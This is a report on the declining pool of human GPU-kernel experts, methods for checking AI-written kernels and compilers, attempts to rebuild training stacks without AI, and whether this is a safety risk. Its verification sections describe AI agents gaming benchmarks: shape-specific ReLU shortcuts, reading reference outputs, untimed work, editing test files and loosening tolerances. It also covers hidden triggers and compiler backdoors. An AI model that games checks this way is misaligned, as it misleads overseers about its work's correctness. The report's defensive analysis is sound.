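|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 8% | 830 | 720 | 590 | 500 |
| 16 | 8% | 730 | 550 | 350 | 200 |
| 16 | 4% | 890 | 800 | 670 | 400 |
| 16 | 12% | 590 | 370 | 200 | 130 |
| 120 | 8% | 1,170 | 1,280 | 1,410 | 1,500 |

An engineer who keeps the same job but directs agents for years may lose the ability to write a kernel unaided, and would then count among those who leave, as a retiree does. If this happened to 4% of experts a year on top of the 8%, the pool would fall to about 370 in ten years instead of 550.

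The decline would also be hard to notice at first. If beginners take six years to become experts, a fall in hiring today wouldn't shrink the pool until the seventh year, and about 770 experts would remain after ten years. Without that delay, about 550 would remain, but about 430 of them would have joined before the drop, so the group would be much more experienced on average and might look stronger than ever. If the number of newcomers then returned to 80 a year, the pool would grow from 550 to only about 800 over another decade.

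### Cheaper kernels and faster teaching

The opposite argument is that demand for experts could grow, because people often buy more of something when it gets cheaper. The model's long-run figure of 200 experts assumes that agents let each expert do the work of five, and that the total amount of work stays at what 1,000 experts do now. If companies commissioned ten times as many kernels, they would need 2,000 experts.

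Plenty of work remains undone. Most operations on less common chips have never had a fast kernel. The serving software that UW SyFI's VibeServe agents wrote matched vLLM and SGLang on a popular setup, but ran 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast on unusual ones. Employers are also still paying to attract people who can do this work. AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon*, a 2026 contest for teams of up to three, offered prizes including $350,000 for one first place.

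Agents may do the extra work too, which weakens this argument. VibeServe's agents worked without human steering, so its gains on unusual setups did not create work for kernel writers. Demand for experts rises only if each additional kernel still needs some human time, either to check it or to fix faults that agents can't. Hume's account suggests this was true at Anthropic, which wanted more engineers even after Claude had matched its best candidates.

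Agents could also increase the supply of experts by teaching. A beginner can ask one to explain a profiler's output or a strange instruction at any hour, and GPU MODE offers free hardware to practise on. In the model, this would increase the supply if more beginners finished their training, and it would shorten the six-year delay. The contest results show what novices can produce with an agent, but nobody has tested what they can do afterwards without one. Stanford instructors' experience with autocomplete suggests that the two can differ, although they published no measurements.

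Demand for experienced engineers could therefore rise while demand for beginners falls. A company that needs people to check agents' work has a strong reason to hire someone with six years of experience, but little reason to pay for a beginner to gain that experience, since a trained engineer can leave for a competitor. Salaries and job advertisements for senior staff would then keep rising while fewer people entered the field.

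## Checking kernels and compilers that AI has written

Companies want experienced engineers partly to decide which kernels written by AI agents are fit to run. An engineer can read the code, compare its output with that of a trusted kernel, test it on random inputs, run it inside a complete model, or ask for a machine-checked proof. These checks are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but even a proof does not rule out every error.

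### Reading the code

Reading a kernel's code can expose a trick that tests miss. Zhang and colleagues, whose KernelBench-Verified is a stricter version of the KernelBench test, found one in a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that turns negative numbers into zero. If the input had exactly the benchmark's shape, the kernel returned it unchanged. The benchmark's inputs were never negative, so the answers were right, and the kernel appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. For other shapes it did the real calculation, so trying other shapes would not have revealed the trick. A programmer could have spotted it in the code without knowing much about GPUs.

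Many other faults need an expert reader, because a kernel that lacks one wait between threads looks almost the same as a correct one. Expert reading is slow. Suppose a company wants a person to read one kernel for each of the 384 tasks in the FastKernels benchmark. If each kernel has 300 lines and an expert reads 200 lines an hour, both of which are assumptions, the job takes

384 × 300 / 200 = 576 hours

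That is more than 14 weeks of full-time work. At 50 lines an hour, which may be more realistic for dense tile code, it takes 2,304 hours, or over a year. Shorter code takes less time to read, so at 200 lines an hour, the original FlashAttention-4 device code takes about 12 hours and the CAKE version about two.

Human reviewers also disagree. In *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), two people independently inspected 120 generated kernels and the results of running them. They reached different verdicts on 29, which a third person settled. Some of the disagreement was about the rules, such as whether a kernel may call a vendor library, rather than what the code did.

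### Comparing outputs within a tolerance

A tester who has a trusted kernel can run both on the same input. The outputs rarely match exactly, even when both kernels are correct, because kernels add numbers in different orders and each order rounds differently. Testers therefore accept an output if it is close enough:

|output − reference| ≤ *a* + *r* × |reference|

Here *a* is a fixed allowance and *r* is a proportional one. Many tests set both to 0.01, but the current version of KernelBench uses 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers.

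A test with a fixed error allowance can miss wrong results when the right answers are very small. One KernelBench task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers, dividing each number's exponential by the total of the exponentials in its row. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) proves that a kernel that returns only zeros must pass. The test inputs lie between 0 and 1, so each exponential is between 1 and 2.72, and each row's total is at least 393,216. No output can therefore exceed 2.72 / 393,216, or about 0.000007, which is 14 times smaller than the allowance. The test also accepted a kernel with a missing wait, one that never wrote half of its outputs, and one that stored every result one place too far to the right.

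Tightening the tolerance creates the opposite problem, where correct kernels fail. Martínez and Sorensen ran a plain textbook matrix multiplication on another task, where each output is the sum of about a million products. Its results differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5, and it failed the test. If the inputs were again between 0 and 1, the outputs were around 260,000, so the difference was about 0.02%, twice what the test allows. The kernel added the products from left to right, and PyTorch added them in a different order. When they switched to a summation method that tracks rounding error, the difference fell to about 0.03.

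A better way to set the tolerance is to measure how much rounding the operation causes. KernelAudit runs the reference in 32 and 64 bits and allows about four times the difference between the two. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) compared kernels with a 64-bit reference on random inputs and set a separate tolerance for each operation and number format. In a small test with planted bugs that Sarkar chose, this method caught all nine buggy kernels and passed all 15 correct ones.

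### Random inputs

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, measured on a much larger scale what random testing misses. They took correct CUDA kernels for 188 KernelBench problems and used fixed rules to insert 10,303 small faults, such as removing a wait or swapping two indices. They kept the 7,384 faulty kernels for which they could find a valid input that gave a wrong answer. Then they ran KernelBench's usual test, with five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01. It missed 16.9% of the faults overall, but the rate varied widely by type:

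| Type of fault | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Adding instead of subtracting | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Swapping rows and columns | 14.4% |
| Meaning of the operation | Breaking ties the wrong way | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Dropping the last partial tile | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | Removing a wait | 27.8% |
| Precision | Keeping totals in 16 bits | 78.6% |

Tests miss boundary faults because the test matrices divide evenly into tiles, so the code for leftover pieces never runs. They miss synchronization faults because threads in small, regular workloads usually finish in a harmless order. They often miss precision faults because the errors are smaller than the tolerance.

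Running more random inputs of the same kind barely helps. If every input is positive, a kernel that leaves out ReLU still gives the right answer. Choosing inputs deliberately helps much more. Two such inputs per problem caught 98.0% of the faults, and 94.8% of faults that Du and colleagues had not used to choose the inputs. But extreme inputs can make correct kernels fail the test. When Du and colleagues rebuilt a published random tester that used very large numbers, it rejected correct kernels 107 times.

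These percentages describe faults that rules inserted, and agents may make different mistakes. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) tested 2,638 AI-written Triton kernels from a public collection whose own pipeline had accepted them. Some of their tests need no tolerance, such as checking that a kernel gives identical output five times in a row, and 39.5% of the kernels failed at least one of these.

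Most of those failures occurred because many of the generated kernels returned an ordinary number when given an infinity or a NaN, whereas PyTorch's version of the operation propagates it. Without the test for this, the failure rate drops to 8.7%. A kernel's author may never have intended it to handle such values, so the higher figure overstates how many kernels would give wrong answers in normal use. But training systems such as ByteDance's use NaNs to detect faults, and a kernel that hides them would let a corrupted run continue.

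Special tools can find some faults that output tests miss. Nvidia's Racecheck, which monitors how threads use shared memory, flagged the softmax kernel with the missing wait. However, it doesn't cover main memory, and it also reported races in Nvidia's own fast matrix kernels. Martínez and Sorensen suspect these were false alarms, and someone has to know enough to tell such reports from real races.

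### Agents that game their tests

Agents try many designs and keep whatever scores best, so they are likely to find any weakness in the test. *KernelBench v0.1*, Stanford's 2025 update to the benchmark, describes the common tricks. Some kernels did nothing, and the checker read the reference's answer, which was still in memory. Others started work that the timer didn't measure. Stanford added more varied random inputs but still advised inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand.

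The data company Databricks had similar trouble in production work. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (Li, Khudia and Jin, September 2026) describes Proteus, a system in which agents write kernels for the specific input sizes a model uses. One early candidate looked fast because it reused compiled code from a previous attempt. Another recorded a series of GPU launches and replayed them together, while the baseline launched each one separately. A third was fast on the input sizes in the visible test but slow on others.

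Proteus now clears old compiled code before each test and times both kernels in the same way, with more than one timer where necessary. It keeps some tests hidden from the agents, times the winners again, and flags any speedup above about 100 times as physically implausible. That flag would have caught the ReLU trick and a kernel in Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), which reported a speedup of 104 times while reading garbage and passed until the company checked that repeated runs gave the same answer. The flag would not catch a kernel that skipped a tenth of its work.

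Databricks concluded that agents produce drafts faster than a company can test them, so testing is the bottleneck. It reports kernels 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best in vLLM, although the largest speedup in the one case it describes in detail is 1.6x. That kernel is safe only for one batch size and layout, so Databricks stores each fast kernel with the shape it is valid for.

AMD's agents have also tried to edit their test files. *GEAK V3* describes AMD's current system, which fixes the correctness test, the benchmark and the measure of success before the agents start. Each agent works in a separate copy of the code, and only a patch that passes becomes the starting point for the next round. This prevents an agent from changing these criteria midway. The protection is weaker when a project has no tests, because the system then generates them, so AI has written both the kernel and its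 test.

A kernel that secretly calls Nvidia's cuBLAS library instead of doing the computation itself spoils a benchmark, but a company that runs it still gets the right answer. KernelAudit compared the verdicts of six test programs with a stricter audit of 716 kernels, some of them deliberately written to cheat. Of the kernels that each program accepted and the audit could decide, 52% to 67% failed the audit. Most of these had called a PyTorch or Nvidia library for work they were supposed to do themselves. In the two main collections, only 4% to 10% of the accepted kernels gave wrong outputs.

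### Running the kernel inside a model

Testing a kernel inside a complete model gives it real inputs, neighboring kernels and a realistic memory layout, which is how FastKernels exposed faults in many kernels that had passed isolated tests. A complete model also gives testers another way to set the tolerance. Oliaro and colleagues ran each reference model twice, recompiling everything in between, and treated the difference between the runs as harmless noise. For language models, they gave both versions of the model the same text and compared the most likely next token at each position, because freely generated answers diverge even between two correct runs.

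Their pass mark is fairly generous. A model scores 100% if its disagreement with the reference stays within the noise and 0% if it disagrees half the time, and it passes with an average of 90%. So a language model could pass even if its most likely token differed from the reference's about 5% of the time. A rare fault, like the one that sometimes dropped Claude's most likely token, might go undetected. Whole-model tests can also miss faults that appear only under an unusual load. The DeepSeek model on AMD chips, for example, scored lower only when the server handled 64 requests at once.

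These tests need many GPUs. Shan and colleagues focus mainly on merge-blocking tests, which stop a change from entering a project until it passes. In June 2026, AMD added such tests to vLLM for eight major groups of features, but a shortage of test machines soon set the work back. The automated tests for AMD's network card under Kubernetes, the software most companies use to run their servers, covered none of what Nvidia's tests covered.

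### Proving kernels correct

A proof that a kernel is correct covers every input, including those no tester thought of. Martínez and Sorensen, of Microsoft Research, had AI agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language in which the programmer specifies what a kernel must compute and a program checks the proof that it does. For matrix multiplication, the specification is that the output equals the product of the two inputs. Kuiper then translates the kernel into CUDA.

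The agents first wrote a kernel that passed ordinary tests, then added the statement and the proof and revised them until the checker accepted both. When a proof failed, the checker pointed to the step it could not confirm, which is more useful to an agent than a wrong answer. The agents produced proved kernels for all 100 single-operation tasks in KernelBench. The proofs rule out reads outside an array, races between threads, and hidden triggers. For example, a kernel with a hidden trigger might behave normally until one particular number appears in its input, and random tests would almost never include that number.

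For most of these kernels, the proof shows only that the kernel would be correct if the chip calculated with perfect precision, so it does not limit rounding error. Only simple operations such as ReLU have a proof that the result is exact to the last bit. There are 14 of these according to the paper's text and 22 according to its appendix. Most of the proofs therefore don't catch precision faults, which are also the faults that tests miss most often.

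Someone has to check the statement being proved, because an agent can prove something weaker than the user wanted. Kuiper has a command that accepts a step without proof, so the researchers searched the finished code for it. A few technical steps remain unproved. Agents also submitted wrappers that called PyTorch and test scripts with loosened tolerances, until the researchers banned both. A person reviewed every kernel. The guarantee still depends on the proof checker, the translation to CUDA, Nvidia's compiler and the chip all working correctly.

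Proof could nevertheless reduce the time experts spend reading. If the statement for each of the 384 kernels took ten lines, an expert could read them all in about 19 hours instead of 576. The main drawback is that the proved kernels are not yet as fast as hand-tuned CUDA. Other researchers try to prove properties of ordinary CUDA code after an agent has written it. ProofWright, one such system, showed that 74% of the kernels for the same 100 tasks were free of memory errors and races, but proved only 14% equivalent to the intended operation.

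### Random programs and a proved compiler

A compiler is harder to check than a kernel because it has to be right for every program it compiles. The best-known test of compilers is Csmith, which Yang, Chen and colleagues described in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Csmith writes random C programs that have only one correct result under the rules of C. Each program prints a number calculated from its variables. The tester compiles the program with several compilers and runs each version. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for at least one program.

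Xavier Leroy and colleagues built the CompCert compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. Csmith found errors in early versions, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. In six years of processor time, it found no case in which the version then in development produced wrong code.

GPU compilers are further from this standard. Kuiper's proofs cover the CUDA source but not the final translation by Nvidia's closed-source `ptxas`. Csmith's method can still work for an agent-written C compiler, but a new language such as CAKE has no second compiler to compare against. Testers can compare CAKE's kernels with expert kernels for the same operation, but they have no reference output for randomly generated programs.

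### A compiler that differs from its source

Reading a compiler's source code does not show what the compiled compiler will do. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, demonstrated this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He changed a C compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source could have seen that change, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes into the new compiler whenever it compiled its own source code.

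Thompson then compiled this version once and deleted both changes from the source. The compiled program still contained them, so people who used it to build a new compiler from the clean source got another compiler with the secret password and the ability to pass it on.

David Wheeler described a remedy in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Suppose that A is the suspect compiler and S is its source code. The tester takes an independent compiler, T, and follows these steps:

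1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, X. X's machine code differs from A's because T chooses different instructions, but X should behave as S specifies.
2. Compile S with X to get Y.
3. Compare Y with A.

If A really comes from S and compiling the same source always gives the same result, Y and A should be bit-for-bit identical. A secret change in A would make them differ. T can have faults of its own, as long as it doesn't insert the same change. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, a widely used C compiler, with Intel's compiler as T.

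The method requires the source code, so outsiders cannot use it on `ptxas`. It also shows only that the compiled program matches its source. If an agent wrote something harmful into the source, both compilers would translate it faithfully, and someone would still have to notice it by reading the source. The comparison is also weaker if the same AI model wrote both compilers, because they could share a flaw.

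### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

AI can do much of the reviewing. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each review 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch under their stricter tests. Both models flagged the same six. People checked those six and found that four were cheating and two were legitimate. The cheats disappeared when the researchers regenerated the kernels without telling the generating models what the test inputs were.

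This is an easy way to find suspicious code, but it cannot show that the other kernels contain no tricks. The two reviewers were also among the seven models that wrote the kernels, and the count would leave out any trick that both overlooked.

Programs written independently can still share mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers separately write the same program and ran each version on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. When Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, however, they never saw most of them give the same wrong answer. Separate teams had developed those compilers over many years, whereas two AI models have probably learned from much of the same public code, and two copies of one model have exactly the same training.

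An AI reviewer should also not share a conversation or memory with the agents that wrote the code. Proteus and AMD's system both carry lessons from one attempt to the next, and a reviewer that relied on a lesson from an undetected cheat might accept the same cheat again. A fixed program that compares numbers has no such memory, so it is safer to let that program decide whether a kernel passes and use AI reviewers to look for reasons to reject it.

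### Which audits need an expert

Good tests are enough to check most kernels that replace a standard operation, because a slow, trusted version already exists to compare against. Software can choose varied inputs, repeat the runs and try the kernel in a complete model. Careful engineers who aren't kernel experts can build most defenses against gaming, such as hidden inputs and a second timer. Experts can also put some of their knowledge into the tests. When Du and colleagues gave an AI test writer their list of fault types, its tests caught nearly three times as many of the hard-to-find faults as random testing did.

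Checking numerical precision often takes an expert, because tests allow small errors and most current proofs don't account for them. An expert has to decide how much error a model can tolerate, and sometimes only a long training run can confirm the decision. Tests can also miss races between threads, since a faulty kernel can give the right answer a thousand times. Experts need to review new operations that have no trusted version, the statements that proofs rely on, and compiler changes when there is no second compiler to compare against. They may also be needed when two kernels disagree, because tests don't always show which one is wrong.

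If a tenth of the 384 kernels fell into these groups, reading them would take one expert about 58 hours at the assumed speed, or a week and a half. The estimate depends on sorting the kernels correctly. The ReLU trick was in one of the simplest kernels, so a company that read only the difficult ones would have relied on tests to catch it.

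## Rebuilding a training system from scratch without AI

If engineers stopped trusting the kernels and compilers that agents had written, they might have to replace them by hand. The difficulty would depend on what they needed to rebuild. The easiest would be a system that can train a small model, such as the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. A competitive kernel library would be harder. Its matrix, attention and communication kernels would have to run nearly as fast as the chip maker's own on a current chip, for inputs of any shape. The hardest would be a frontier-scale training system, which has to keep tens of thousands of chips working for months.

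Most of the public evidence comes from small training stacks that programmers wrote to learn, teach or compete.

### What the small stacks have trained

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote *llm.c* to train GPT-2 in plain C and CUDA, without PyTorch. By May 2024 it had about 4,000 lines (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). His later project, *nanochat* (2025), uses PyTorch and covers every stage from the tokenizer to a chat page in around 8,000 lines (Willison, 2025, *nanochat*). OpenAI spent about $43,000 training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat now trains a model of similar ability for $48.

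The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) explain in *Modded-NanoGPT* that the organizers took the target loss from llm.c's result and started from its PyTorch training code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

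tinygrad goes deeper. George Hotz, who blogs as geohot, started this framework in 2020 and runs a six-person company around it. In *Five years of tinygrad* (geohot, 2025), he counted 18,935 lines, which include a compiler and drivers.

The closest thing to a rebuild without AI is llm.mojo, a 2026 version of llm.c in Modular's Mojo language. According to ulmentflam's post *Llm.🔥* on Modular's forum, one person wrote the kernels in about four weeks.

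| Stack | Lines of code | People | What it trained | Time and cost | Speed against PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llm.c | 4,000 | Karpathy and volunteers | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 90 minutes on eight A100s, $20 | 7% faster |
| nanochat | 8,000 | Karpathy and volunteers | A chatbot on a par with the largest GPT-2 | 2 hours on eight H100s, $48 | Uses PyTorch |
| Speedrun | Varies by record | 36 | A 124-million-parameter model | 1.43 minutes on eight H100s, about $0.57 | Uses PyTorch |
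| llm.mojo | 16,993 in the kernel library | One | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | About four days on one GB10 | 3.8 times as fast on a GB10 |
| tinygrad | 18,935 | Six staff and volunteers | A digit recognizer, as its sample program | About 5 seconds | Faster on "many workloads", by Hotz's account |

The speedrun's cost is based on nanochat's price of $24 an hour for eight H100s, and llm.mojo's four days are based on the assumption that it ran at its benchmark speed throughout.

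llm.mojo's 3.8-fold speedup over PyTorch on the GB10 is less impressive than it looks, because PyTorch was probably running badly on that machine. llm.c ran at the same speed as llm.mojo there, so it must also have been 3.8 times as fast as PyTorch, but Karpathy measured llm.c's lead over PyTorch at only 7%.

Each student in Stanford's CS336 builds a small training stack, including the tokenizer and the optimizer, with minimal scaffolding. One person can therefore learn to write such a stack within a term.

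### How much AI help the authors had

Karpathy called nanochat "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)", according to Gizmodo's *Even the Inventor of Vibe Coding Says Vibe Coding Can't Cut It*. He had tried agents a few times and found them unhelpful. In an interview excerpted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he said the work took him a bit more than a month. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that agents basically didn't work before December 2025 and have worked since. In March 2026 his agents spent two days on nanochat and cut its training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). So nanochat may be one of the last projects of its kind that an expert had a practical reason to write by hand.

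People did most of the work on the speedrun too. METR found four records credited to both a person and an AI agent. One of those agents noticed that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months. Agents have since done more. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs on a track that allows changes mainly to the optimizer, and cut the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930.

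Under the rules of tiny corp's *tinygrad*, maintainers will close anything from a new contributor that looks even close to AI-written. The project is not free of AI, though, since established contributors may use it if they disclose it, and the test instructions include a line addressed to agents.

ulmentflam is the most precise about this. The kernels and the training code are hand-written without language models, but AI helped with the tests and with a later round of optimization. On an Apple M4 Max, the first working version took 3,627 milliseconds per training step, more than four times as long as PyTorch. The final version took 499, which is faster than PyTorch. ulmentflam doesn't say how much of that sevenfold gain came from the AI-assisted round, so the project is good evidence that one person can write a working trainer unaided and much weaker evidence about speed.

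### What they did not write

The table shows which layers the authors wrote themselves ("new") and where the others came from.

| Layer | llm.c | llm.mojo | nanochat and speedrun | tinygrad | CS336 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and training loop | New | New | New | New | New |
| Backward pass | New | New | PyTorch | New | PyTorch |
| Matrix multiplication | cuBLAS | cuBLAS on Nvidia, new on Apple | PyTorch | New | PyTorch |
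| Attention kernel | New, or cuDNN | New | FlashAttention-3 | New | New, in Triton |
| Collective operations | NCCL | Modular | PyTorch and NCCL | New | PyTorch |
| Kernel compiler | Nvidia | Modular | Nvidia | New, apart from LLVM | Triton and Nvidia |
| Driver | Nvidia | Nvidia or Apple | Nvidia | New for AMD | Nvidia |
| Chip and firmware | Nvidia | Nvidia or Apple | Nvidia | AMD and others | Nvidia |
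| Training data | FineWeb | FineWeb | FineWeb, or Nvidia's ClimbMix | Public datasets | Students filter raw web pages |

Most of the stacks rely on a vendor's library for matrix multiplication, which accounts for nearly all the arithmetic. Less famous projects do too. *An 80M-parameter language model written from scratch in Rust and HIP*, for example, used no framework but sent every matrix multiplication through AMD's hipBLAS library.

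Karpathy made this choice deliberately. llm.c includes hand-written kernels for teaching, but calls cuBLAS by default because that takes one line and is much faster. He also warned contributors that he might reject a change that added 500 lines of complicated C for a 2% gain in speed. Chip makers write their libraries largely to get such gains, and llm.c is short partly because it relies on that longer code.

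METR's analysis of the speedrun shows a similar dependence. Techniques taken straight from papers or libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ones by 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by 1.6, which multiply to the total speedup of about 31 times. One contributor cut the record from 7.2 minutes to 5.03 mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch feature. Contributors did write some kernels, but *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that a custom Triton kernel for one type of matrix multiplication saved about a second, while FlashAttention-3 saved three.

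llm.c and llm.mojo also relied on existing software to check their code. Both projects' tests compare their loss with PyTorch's over ten training steps, and llm.mojo's also compare 16 sets of gradients. Such tests matter because a trainer can fail silently. In llm.mojo, a pointer that worked on Nvidia chips made Apple's chip read from the wrong memory. Every attention score came back as zero, softmax gave every token equal weight, and the model ran without an error but learned nothing.

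A team without a trusted reference could check gradients by changing one weight *w* by a small amount *h* in each direction:

gradient ≈ [loss(*w* + *h*) − loss(*w* − *h*)] / 2*h*

If the loss were *w*², with *w* = 3 and *h* = 0.01, the method would give (9.0601 − 8.9401) / 0.02 = 6, the correct gradient. Checking each weight takes two extra runs of the model, so testers can check only a sample of the 124 million weights. The method catches errors in the backward pass but not in the model itself, such as attention that reads only zeros.

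### One person can rebuild a small model

These projects are strong evidence that people could rebuild a small model without AI. The ideas fit in a few thousand lines of code, and one person can understand all of them. The compute is cheap, and two authors each needed about a month.

llm.c, nanochat, the speedrun and llm.mojo all descend from Karpathy's code, and ulmentflam had a finished C program to translate, so these projects are not independent demonstrations. They show that a person can rebuild GPT-2 from good public examples. CS336 adds some independent evidence, since its students are not allowed to consult existing implementations.

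### Kernel libraries and drivers

People have written competitive kernels by hand. Dao wrote FlashAttention-2 alone, and another programmer got within about 5% of cuBLAS on matrix multiplication. But each kernel covers a single operation, and both programmers used Nvidia's compiler.

tinygrad is the best test of whether a small team can replace a whole vendor stack, since it needs only about 25 basic operations from each new chip and its compiler builds every kernel from them. In *can tinygrad win* (geohot, 2025), Hotz compared its size with ChatGPT's estimates of 3.3 million lines for PyTorch and 400,000 for JAX. He argued that the larger projects are mostly code for staying compatible with other code.

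Some of the extra code has a purpose, however. AMD's open Linux driver has passed six million lines, largely because of automatically generated files that describe each GPU, according to *Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code* (2026). Felix Kuehling, a long-time architect of AMD's driver, saw "many problems" when he reviewed tinygrad's own, then-new code for talking to AMD chips. Closed parts also delayed tiny corp, which put its AMD plans aside until it could see and rebuild the driver and firmware itself, according to TechPowerUp.

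The company has since written its own AMD drivers, and reaching its next goal would be much better evidence. AMD has hired it to train Llama 405B on MI350Xs for MLPerf, the industry's public benchmark of training speed. In July 2025 Hotz said the work was due in a year and had to match Nvidia's speed. AMD's own June 2026 entries did not include Llama 405B, and the largest language model trained from scratch in them had 8 billion parameters (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*).

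A small team would also have to write a communication library. When ulmentflam asked Modular for collective operations that work on chips from every maker, a Modular developer replied that the company would have to build its own library and didn't have the engineering time.

### Frontier scale

None of these stacks has come near the conditions of a frontier run. nanochat's model trains on eight GPUs in two hours and takes about 4 × 10^19 operations, around 500,000 times fewer than a frontier model by Peake's estimate. At Llama 3's failure rate, hardware or software trouble would interrupt about one such run in 3,000, so nanochat's users learn almost nothing about recovery. llm.mojo's long run did crash twice because of hardware faults, and ulmentflam restarted it from a checkpoint without losing progress (ulmentflam's *gpt2-124m-fineweb-mojo*). But the run used a single GPU, so ulmentflam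 didn't have to debug a hung collective operation or search for the faulty machine.

Results from small models do not always hold for larger ones. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy warned that settings tuned on a small model did not carry over to a larger one. But the Muon optimizer, which Jordan and Bernstein introduced in the speedrun, later helped train Kimi K2, a frontier-scale model.

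The better evidence that people can build a frontier system is that Meta trained Llama 3 and DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024, when, by Karpathy's account, agents barely worked. Many of those engineers are still in the field. But they worked in large, well-funded teams with years of accumulated tools, and their success is weaker evidence of what people could do if they learned the work after agents had taken over most of it.

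### A timed rebuild

A direct test would give teams a fixed time to rebuild a system on computers with no access to AI, though they could use papers, manuals and ordinary compilers. Organizers would record when each team first passed, how fast its code ran and which faults it missed. The table lists suggested tasks for each goal, with computing costs based on $3 per GPU-hour.

| Goal | Task | Pass mark | Computing cost |
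|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Write GPT-2's model, gradients, kernels and trainer in a month | The speedrun's target loss | Under $100 per run |
| Kernel library | Write matrix, attention and AllReduce kernels for a newly released chip | 90% of the vendor's speed on hidden input shapes, with no wrong results | A few rented machines |
| Frontier scale | Train for two weeks on 512 GPUs while organizers cause faults | 90% useful time, with every fault traced | About $520,000 |

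The chip in the kernel task should be new because participants will have read the published designs for older ones. Organizers should also plant a compiler fault and a missing wait, since a team that writes fast code may still be unable to find someone else's mistake. In the last task, failures would occur naturally only about every four days on 512 GPUs, so organizers would have to create more, as Meta's engineers did to test their diagnostic tool. The task would still be only a substitute for frontier scale, but repeating Llama 3's 54-day stretch on 16,384 GPUs would cost about $64 million.

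If every team consisted of veterans, the test would measure skills that people gained before AI agents arrived. A fairer design would include engineers who started after 2025, and would give some teams AI so that organizers could see how much worse the others did without it.

Nobody appears to have published a test of people rebuilding a training system from scratch without AI. The nearest equivalent, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), tests AI agents. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent gets the code for one speedrun record, sometimes with hints, and has to reproduce the next improvement. METR proposes starting agents at a chosen point in the speedrun's history and comparing their progress with what people achieved from there. The same tasks would work for testing people without AI, but the existing record can't replace that experiment because it leaves out failed attempts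 and the hours each contributor spent.

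## Is a small pool of experts a safety risk?

A shortage of people who can write fast kernels or trace a compiler fault is a safety problem only if people will one day need those skills. The argument that they will has four steps:

1. AI agents write most kernels, compilers and communication libraries.
2. Fewer people understand this code.
3. A time comes when people cannot trust AI systems, or cannot use them.
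4. The remaining experts cannot check, repair or rebuild the code in time.

Nobody appears to have published this argument specifically about kernels or compilers. The closest is *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which makes a similar argument about all the code that AI writes for AI laboratories. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, some observers expect automated AI research to weaken human understanding and control, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

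### Older versions of the argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised this worry long before AI agents, about factories and aircraft cockpits where automation leaves people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, and knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through running it. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Companies also install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is working.

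Kernel reviewers are in a similar position. Most of them learned by writing kernels, and the newest agents now beat experts on some kernel tests. But Bainbridge's hardest cases were systems that people must stabilize within seconds or minutes, such as an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Training is closer to that case, because operators can stop a run and resume it from a checkpoint. A model that hospitals relied on all day would be closer to the aircraft, because shutting it down would disrupt care.

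*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that a programmer's main product is an understanding of why each part of the program is as it is and how to change it. One of its examples is a compiler that a second group of programmers had to extend. They had the annotated code, the design notes and advice from the group that wrote it. They still proposed several patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, even though the documents discussed the better way at length. The original group spotted these mistakes instantly. Other programmers later took over without that help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

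Naur called a program dead once the team that understood it had broken up. A dead program can still run, and the loss shows only when someone needs to change it. Naur thought documents alone could never restore that understanding, and he advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

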